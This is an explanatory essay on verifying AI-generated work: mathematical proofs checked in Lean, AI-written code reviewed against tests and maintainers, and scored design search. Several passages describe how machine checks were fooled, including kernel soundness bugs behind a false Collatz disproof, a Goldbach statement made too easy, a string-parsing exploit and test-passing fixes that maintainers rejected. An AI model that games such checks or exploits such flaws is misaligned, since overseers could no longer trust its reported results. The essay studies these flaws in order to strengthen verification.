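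However, Wentworth's two tasks differ from the two that the class NP compares. In the Facebook example, one person finds a group of friends in a given network and another checks that group against the same network. In the halting example, the generator can choose any program, but the checker must judge whichever program it is given. If both face the same problem and it has a single right answer, checking cannot be much harder than generating, because the checker can redo the work and compare. Redoing the work doesn't help when there are many acceptable answers, since an engineer can design a sound bridge of her own without learning whether someone else's different design will stand.

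Supervising an AI system falls between these cases. The supervisor chooses the task, but the system chooses which of many possible solutions to submit, and may submit one the supervisor would never have thought of.

### Rejecting what cannot be checked

A supervisor does not have to judge every possible program. If she can't tell whether one halts, she can ask for a simpler program or a proof that this one halts. Leike reasons similarly about AI-generated alignment research. He thinks developers should mistrust such research anyway and discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate.

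Many websites already apply such a policy to what their users write. HTML, the language of web pages, can carry harmful scripts, and it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. These sites therefore make users write in a much more limited notation that software can convert safely, which means users lose most of what HTML can do.

A supervisor of AI would face a similar tradeoff. If she accepts only programs without loops, she can be sure that they all halt, but most useful programs contain loops. If mathematicians had accepted only proofs that an expert could follow, they would have had to reject the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture when it appeared. The system can sometimes supply a simpler version or a certificate with another attempt, but if the best solution has no simple version, the supervisor has to settle for a worse one.

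The policy also relies on the supervisor knowing what she cannot check. If code looks certain to halt but contains a subtle error that keeps it running forever, she may have no doubts to act on. Another reviewer or AI system could point out the error, which should then be easy to confirm, so she can expect help with individual errors. But even after fixing every reported error, she still doesn't know how many remain.

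### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Even a check that is right 95% of the time can let through as much bad work as good if good work is rare. Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are correct, and the check passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. On average, it passes 47.5 of the 50 correct candidates and 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones.

In general,

share of passed candidates that are correct = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

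where b is the share of all candidates that are correct, t is the share of correct candidates that the check passes, and f is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong candidates that it passes. With the same check, if half of the candidates are correct to begin with, 95% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% are correct to begin with, the figure is 16%. The same reviewer can thus be reliable on routine work and unreliable on difficult problems, where most attempts fail.

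If only 5% of candidates are correct before checking, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%, or one wrong candidate in 2,000, for 99% of the passed candidates to be correct. A supervisor can lower the rate by rejecting anything doubtful, but she then rejects more correct work too. If a stricter check passed 0.5% of wrong candidates and only half of the correct ones, about 84% of what passed would be correct.

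A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would pass about 45 of the remaining correct candidates and two or three of the wrong ones, so 95% of those that passed would be correct. If both checks tend to make the same errors, all 47.5 wrong candidates may pass again. Burns and colleagues expected a weak supervisor's errors to be systematic in this way.

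Checking proposed factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them has a false acceptance rate of zero, barring a computing error. Weis could have tried a trillion wrong pairs without accepting one, so exact verification can make an unreliable generator useful even if nearly all its attempts fail. An accurate but inexact judgement can do this only if a fair share of the candidates are already good. The calculation also assumes that the false acceptance rate stays fixed, but it may change if a developer trains the generator to pass the check.

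### The gap within a single model

A language model can both answer questions and judge answers, so researchers can compare the two abilities in one system. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) defines the generation–verification gap as how much a model's output improves when the model scores its own answers and gives more weight to those it scores highly. The output may not improve if the model is no better at judging answers than at producing them.

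A model can learn to judge solutions that it cannot produce. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but there is no known fast way to find one in every network. The researchers trained a small model with a billion parameters on pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect. On new networks, it preferred the correct route 99.3% of the time, but when asked to produce routes itself, it produced no correct ones.

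This is surprising because the model's scores came from the same probabilities that it used to write routes. For a problem x and an answer y, the score was

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the probability that the trained model would write y, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. The score depends on how much more probable training has made an answer, and the answer can remain very improbable. For example, if the probability of a correct route rises from one in a billion to one in 50 million while those of incorrect routes barely change, the scores will separate the two perfectly, but the model will still almost never write a correct route.

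Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this computational gap from two others. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and writing it. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when a person can pick a name from a list but not recall it unaided. They studied factual gaps by inventing 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and training eight open models on ten paraphrases of each.

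The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. With enough training this gap usually closed, although it persisted throughout in one of the smaller models. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

They found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. This gives an average accuracy of 84% for evaluation, 34 points higher than for generation. But guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%,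 the 84% becomes 68%, which reduces the advantage to about 18 points. The model's judgement would also be a poor filter if most claims were false. If only 5% of the proposed scores were correct, about three-quarters of those it accepted would be wrong.

Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers to the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers to open questions, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the old and the new. The training data did not include any statement that the old answers were now false, and people who publish new information seldom state what it replaces.

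After such an update, a model generates better than it evaluates. West and colleagues had reported a more general form of this in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), finding that models can generate things they fail to understand. A model may therefore be better or worse at judging work on a task than at doing the task itself, so a developer who wants to use a model as a supervisor has to test its judgements separately, on questions where somebody already knows the answer.

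## Mathematical proof: what a machine check establishes

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean without relying on anyone's judgement. This makes mathematics the strongest example of a field where AI systems' work is easy to verify.

Checking a proof by hand is slow even for experts. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and after two months of checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to close.

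### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. Its users share a library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on.

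LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with about the simplest theorem possible:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The theorem's name comes first, then the statement, between the colon and the `:=`, and then the proof. Here the proof is `rfl`, which means both sides compute to the same value. A small program called the kernel computes both sides, gets 2 each time and accepts the theorem. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would get 2 and 3 and reject the same proof.

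For harder theorems, a person or an AI system writes a series of commands, and Lean turns them into a proof object that spells out every logical step. The kernel then checks that the steps follow the rules and prove the statement. If the software that builds the proof object contains errors, the kernel should still reject any faulty object it produces. The kernel accepts a correct proof whether it came from a professor, a chatbot or a random search.

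The kernel is therefore an extreme example of a weak supervisor. It cannot find proofs or distinguish an important theorem from a dull one, but it can check proofs produced by the strongest AI systems. Its false acceptance rate is close to zero, like that of checking a factorization by multiplying the proposed factors.

Until recently, translating proofs into a formal language took the most work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now do most of this translation. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement,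 but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena Project blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that about 45% of the papers in this release came with Lean code. The three withdrawn papers, which shared a sign error, had none. This is what one would expect if formal checking works, since Lean's kernel should reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign, but three papers are too few to show much.

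Lean code published with a paper may not prove the paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It published the code it had, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formal proofs were unfinished at the time.

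### Four questions about a Lean file

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? And does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

To show how a formal statement can go wrong, he gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

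`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well-formed. To fix it, the author has to add the condition that a, b and c are greater than zero.

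Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, because no proof would pass. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made such a mistake in formalizing the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis required the sum minus the target to equal zero, rather than requiring the sum to equal the target. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it replaces any negative result with 0. It therefore computes 6 − 20 as 0, so the primes 3 and 3 appear to add up to 20, and to every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 even targets with exact arithmetic, the pair was right only for 6.

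Mismatches also happen by accident. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website that AI agents write, describes how the agents applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's mathematical claims. It reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but that thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The agents corrected these statements and left twenty smaller problems for later.

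Compiling the code sounds like a formality, but it can require a lot of hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A clean build on that kind of machine takes almost six hours. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because, as Lean FRO's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns, building a Lean project can run arbitrary commands. (Lean FRO is the organisation that develops Lean.)

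Lean code can compile without proving what its author says it proves. Authors can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and they can add axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. A tool called comparator guards against both. The person checking the work supplies a trusted file containing the statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the prover supplies the proof in a separate file. Comparator confirms that the statements in the two files are identical and that the proof uses no axioms outside the list, then rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel.

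Anthropic used comparator on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a reference statement that relied only on Mathlib. The proof uses no axioms beyond Mathlib's three standard ones. Claude introduced many definitions, some of them narrower than the usual ones, but they cannot weaken the final theorem because its statement does not use them. A supervisor can therefore ignore nearly all of the 13 million lines when deciding what has been proved.

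### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's last question became urgent in the summer of 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 when a simple procedure is repeated. The procedure halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. The kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean users can define new types of mathematical object in terms of existing ones. For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel generated a simpler version to check, which left out any parameters the definition never used. The kernel therefore did not check the expressions users supplied for those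 parameters. An invalid expression there could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Ordinary use of Lean would not have triggered the bug, because the software in front of the kernel catches such expressions. But a program can bypass that software and send a definition straight to the kernel.

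Lean users can also check a proof with independent kernels written by other programmers. The best known, nanoda, also accepted the false disproof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) blame blind spots that the two checkers shared. De Moura's account contradicts this, describing a different bug in each. The official kernel failed to check one expression, whereas nanoda checked it but failed to verify a type name inside it. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. It passed only in an outdated version of nanoda, whose developers had fixed their bug the week before.

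The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson still doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares them to a spare car that is towed everywhere and won't start when the first one breaks down. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further programming mistakes, and the independent checker nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found. These cases show that a second checker can reject proofs the official kernel would accept, but not that one has ever saved a mathematician from a false theorem, because the mistakes came from deliberate searches for bugs.

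Not all of these kernels are fully independent. A third, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug, because its programmers had copied that part of the official kernel's design. But Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes another bogus proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, and that lean4lean would probably have rejected.

Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that, roughly, it will never accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler and other software needed to run con-leche might still contain bugs. A translation into another programming language, which uses a different compiler, reduces this risk.

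In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a short, invalid proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof relied on a flaw in how Lean cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel's rules.

However, nobody seems to have caught an AI system cheating in this way on its own initiative. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that the only agents he has seen try to exploit Lean's bugs were explicitly instructed to. Breitner created con-leche, which mathematicians used in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A formal proof that has an exact statement, uses the standard axioms and passes several independent checks gives stronger grounds for accepting a theorem than almost any human review could.

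### When the formal and written proofs differ

A machine check of a theorem does not necessarily cover the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and its code compiled, so the check established the theorem but not the written proof.

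They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had proved that solutions can become infinite in finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid, and published a paper together with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

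Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem itself is correct, and they do not say that the paper's version is wrong. Their point matters most to mathematicians who want to build on the rest of the paper, because anyone who uses the four-derivative bound in another proof is relying on a claim that Lean has not checked.

They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. Like Wentworth's halting example, this result is about all possible cases, so it doesn't mean that a particular paper is impossible to translate. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that tries to translate papers faithfully. Its instructions require every intermediate lemma in the paper to appear in the Lean code with a matching statement, and the formal proof to follow the paper's method. The kernel cannot check either requirement,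 so someone still has to judge whether the translation meets them.

A difference between the two versions can also expose a mistake in the paper. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, used AI agents to formalise a theorem behind a landmark result in quantum computing. The work took 63 days, corrected conditions and error bounds in the published proof, and produced a stronger version of the main theorem.

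### Proof without understanding

DeMillo and Lipton have a more basic objection to OpenAI's manuscripts. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify and reuse its proof. They think OpenAI's release bypasses this process and overwhelms it with more papers than anyone can read.

Part of their argument is about definitions. Euler's formula says that in a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the total is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to work out which solids the formula applies to. A kernel could not have done this, since it only checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions it receives.

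DeMillo and Lipton are less convincing when they predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems. When they published this, Lean had already accepted a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

DeMillo and Lipton's main objection, which would apply even if the software and the definitions were perfect, is that a formal proof nobody can read shows that a theorem is true but not why. A student can't learn a technique from such a proof and apply it to another problem. They compare the result to knowing the trillionth digit of π. They suggest that an AI company should instead choose one theorem, present it at a mathematics conference and send someone who can answer questions about it.

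Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, has a different view of what mathematics is for. He cares about its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On this view, a proof that nobody understands is still valuable. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true, but will probably never read the proof.

Formal proof can also help people with arguments they find hard to follow. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to Lean FRO (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections. The team also used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze later called Lean an assistant for finding a way through a jungle.

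The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that both sides are partly right. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own work, Claude described it as "not readable as mathematics". The published files have no comments, and about a fifth of their lines are copies of declarations elsewhere in the proof. Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow. The lack of readability does little harm here, because mathematicians already had Wiles's argument. With a new theorem, they might have only the formal proof and a paper that doesn't quite match it.

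How serious this is depends on what people want from the system. A developer who needs a reward for training can use a reliable yes or no. A mathematician who hopes to learn from the system, or to decide where its research should go next, also needs to understand the ideas.

### What people still have to read

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why no program can do all of the checking. Suppose a mathematician wants software to confirm that a formal statement matches the question she has in mind. The software can only compare formal statements with each other, so someone first has to write her question formally, and that version then needs the same check. Eventually a person has to read a formal statement and decide whether it means what the mathematician intended.

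Checking the translation into Lean often takes very little reading. Anyone who knows Lean can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, because it uses only whole numbers, powers and equality. An earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, contained 249 pages of mathematics, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader who wants to check the translation needs to read only twelve formal statements.

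Some mathematicians already work this way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean code. The author chose the questions and checked the main formal definitions and statements, but also read the main text in full and reviewed the proofs in the appendix.

In more specialised fields, the formal statement alone can require a lot of code. Mathlib does not yet contain all the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Buzzard found that one proposed formal statement of it relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. A reader might have to understand all of that code to know what a proof of the statement would establish.

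The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

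He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for many possible mistakes. If Axiom's system had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But a proof could still pass if a mistake made the theorem easier, like the one in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach. To rule that out, someone who knows both Lean and a good deal of group theory has to read the 5,600 lines.

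## Software, science and engineering: what checking costs

A mathematician who trusts Lean to check a proof can often read only the theorem's statement. Most other work has no such exact statement, so someone has to decide what to check and how much time and money to spend on it. Fields differ in what a check costs, how long it takes, how noisy it is (how often it gives the wrong result by chance or error) and what it leaves out.

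| Work | Check | Cost | Time | Noise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Automated tests | Almost nothing per run, once someone has written them | Seconds to hours | Low | Untested inputs, readability, ease of later changes |
| Code | Review by a maintainer | Skilled labour | Minutes to days | High | Flaws the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Code with a formal proof | Proof checker | Some computing, plus an exact specification | Seconds to hours | Close to none | Anything the theorem doesn't mention, and the software around it |
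| Engineering design | Scoring program | Computing, plus someone to write the score | Seconds to hours | None for exact geometry, more for simulations | Whether a better design exists, and any goal missing from the score |
| Hurricane forecast | Comparison with the storm | Little, since agencies track storms anyway | Up to five days | Low for position, higher for wind speed | Rain, flooding, whether warnings helped |
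| Drug candidate | Clinical trials | Often tens of millions of dollars for one large trial | Years | High for each patient, lower across thousands | Rare or very late effects, patients unlike those in the trial |
| New material | X-ray pattern read by software | Little per sample, once the laboratory exists | Minutes to hours | High when two structures look alike | Whether the material is new or useful |

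Easy checks mostly test something narrow. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, classes "whether code passes a specific test" as easy to verify and whether code fulfils a specification as hard to verify. Even for the same code, the second question covers far more, so a supervisor who checks only the first still needs someone to judge the rest.

### Code that passes its tests

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives a website like Instagram as an example of work that is easy to verify. Engineers need years to write the code, but any layperson can quickly check whether the site works. This is true only of the parts a layperson can see. She can upload a photo and confirm that it appears, but she can't tell from using the site whether it stores passwords safely or whether another engineer could change the code without breaking it.

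Automated tests miss whatever their writers didn't think to include, as with the appointments function. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model 500 real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on its fixes. To find out how much these tests miss, METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes written by AI.

METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who or what had written them. It also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR reports each model's result as a share of that figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half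 of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem, despite passing tests meant to check that they solved it. METR also estimated the length of task, in the time a person would need, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed half the time. This was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take people a similar amount of time.

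The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so current models may do much better. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The result is better evidence about the tests, since maintainers would have sent back a lot of the work that passed them.

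METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 attempts that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. A supervisor who relied on the tests would have missed this work.

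Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of those problems.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

The maintainers rejected a third of the fixes their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that human review is a noisy standard. Some of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of those fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. But reviewers also accept changes that don't do what was promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made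 performance worse on the main workload.

Many of these fixes came with tests, but most of the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave no evidence that the fixes had done anything. A reviewer could have found this out by running each test before and after the change.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that requires an agent's tests to fail on the original code. Their company, Cognition, sells a coding agent and designed FrontierCode to measure whether maintainers would accept a change. The benchmark runs ordinary tests, limits which files a change may touch, and uses a language model to grade style against written criteria.

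In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so a test of the output could not have detected the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. A maintainer had anticipated this and made it grounds for rejection.

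More than 20 maintainers wrote down that kind of judgement for 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task and more than 6,000 hours in total. To test the checks, they wrote bad solutions that the checks might accept and unusual good ones that the checks might reject. The effort may be justified for a benchmark, because developers can reuse the checks on any number of models, but a company would rarely spend a week preparing to check a change that takes an afternoon to write.

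### Reviewing twice as much code

Companies therefore still rely on people to read code, and AI is increasing how much there is to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of code changes merged per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

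Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to developers whose use had not changed in the same month. By this conservative method, AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The true figure could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09, because AI may also have caused some of the growth that all developers shared.

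The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume about three times as large.

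Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of changes, down from 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to soon open a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures, like the similar one at Anthropic, don't count flaws that nobody has noticed. The results may also mean that much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary.

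Reviewers don't always regard passing tests as sufficient. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether, once a change had passed all automated checks, they would accept it without asking its author for more explanation. For small clean-ups, 86.2% would if a person had written the change and 73.6% if AI had. For added tests, the figures were 79.5% and 61.5%. Reviewers evidently rely on what they know about an author to judge what the tests don't cover, and they trust an AI author less. This may be reasonable, since a colleague who wrote the code can usually explain it and will have to deal with the consequences.

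### A proved program and the bugs around it

A formal proof covers every possible input, including those that no tester would think of. In early 2026 an AI system translated zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, into Lean and proved a theorem about the result. As de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents it, the theorem covers any data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level:

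decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Compressing the data and then decompressing it always gives back the original, an important property that no amount of testing could establish for every input. But this property doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover speed, memory use or whether other programs can read the compressed files.

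kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing the program by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to try to make it crash. The proofs and documentation were removed so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn that the code was supposed to be correct. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

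One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and the program used this figure without comparing it to the size of the file. If a 156-byte file listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program would crash trying to reserve the memory.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program depends on. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. Computers usually hold such numbers in 64 bits, so the largest possible n is 2⁶⁴ − 1. Adding 24 gives 2⁶⁴ + 23, which doesn't fit, and the computer keeps only the 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, which can overwrite other data in memory.

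Neither bug contradicts the theorem. Because of the proof, a reviewer doesn't have to check the verified code, but she still has to know that the archive reader is one of the unproved parts, and she can't learn that from the theorem.

A specification can be quick to read when it is itself a simple program. De Moura wrote three lines of code that apply a function to every item in a tree, a branching data structure. He then asked an AI system for a version that handled very deep trees better, along with a proof that both versions give the same result. The system returned 70 lines, but a reader only needs to understand the original three to know what the new code computes. De Moura thinks AI will soon draft specifications too, but a person will still have to confirm them, as with the statements of theorems. No similarly short program captures what users want from a website or a hospital's record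 system.

### Searching with a scoring program

Engineers sometimes want the best design they can find, and can measure how good each one is. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is built for such problems. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model along with their scores.
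2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and measures the result.
4. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions for later rounds to build on.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. The scoring program checks that all 66 corners of the small hexagons lie inside the large one and that none of the 55 pairs of small hexagons overlap. If both conditions hold, the score depends only on the large hexagon's side length, and shorter is better. AlphaEvolve reduced this length to 3.931, from a previous record of 3.943.

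Like Lean's kernel, the scoring program can check a solution without an explanation of why it works. The kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, while the program's score also lets AlphaEvolve rank designs that fall short of the record. A design with a side of 3.95 is better than one with a side of 3.96, even though neither beats the record. If the program reported only whether a design broke the record, nearly every attempt would get the same result and AlphaEvolve would have little to build on.

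But the score can't show that 3.931 is the smallest side possible. In practical engineering, people usually care about more than they can put into a score. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, scoring each method on a simulation built from past workloads. The winning method recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Besides how well it used the machines, the engineers liked that it was a short formula they could read, debug and predict. They also had to check whether it worked in real data centres as it had in the simulation.

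### Forecasts that the weather settles

No one can check a hurricane forecast when it is made, but within days anyone can. The US National Hurricane Center predicts where a storm's centre will be up to five days ahead. Afterwards it measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions, which is the track error. It compares this with the error of a simple baseline that relies on past storms and the current storm's motion:

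skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses by 300 miles and the forecast by 100, the forecast's skill is 67%. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology could calculate this, whatever method produced the forecast.

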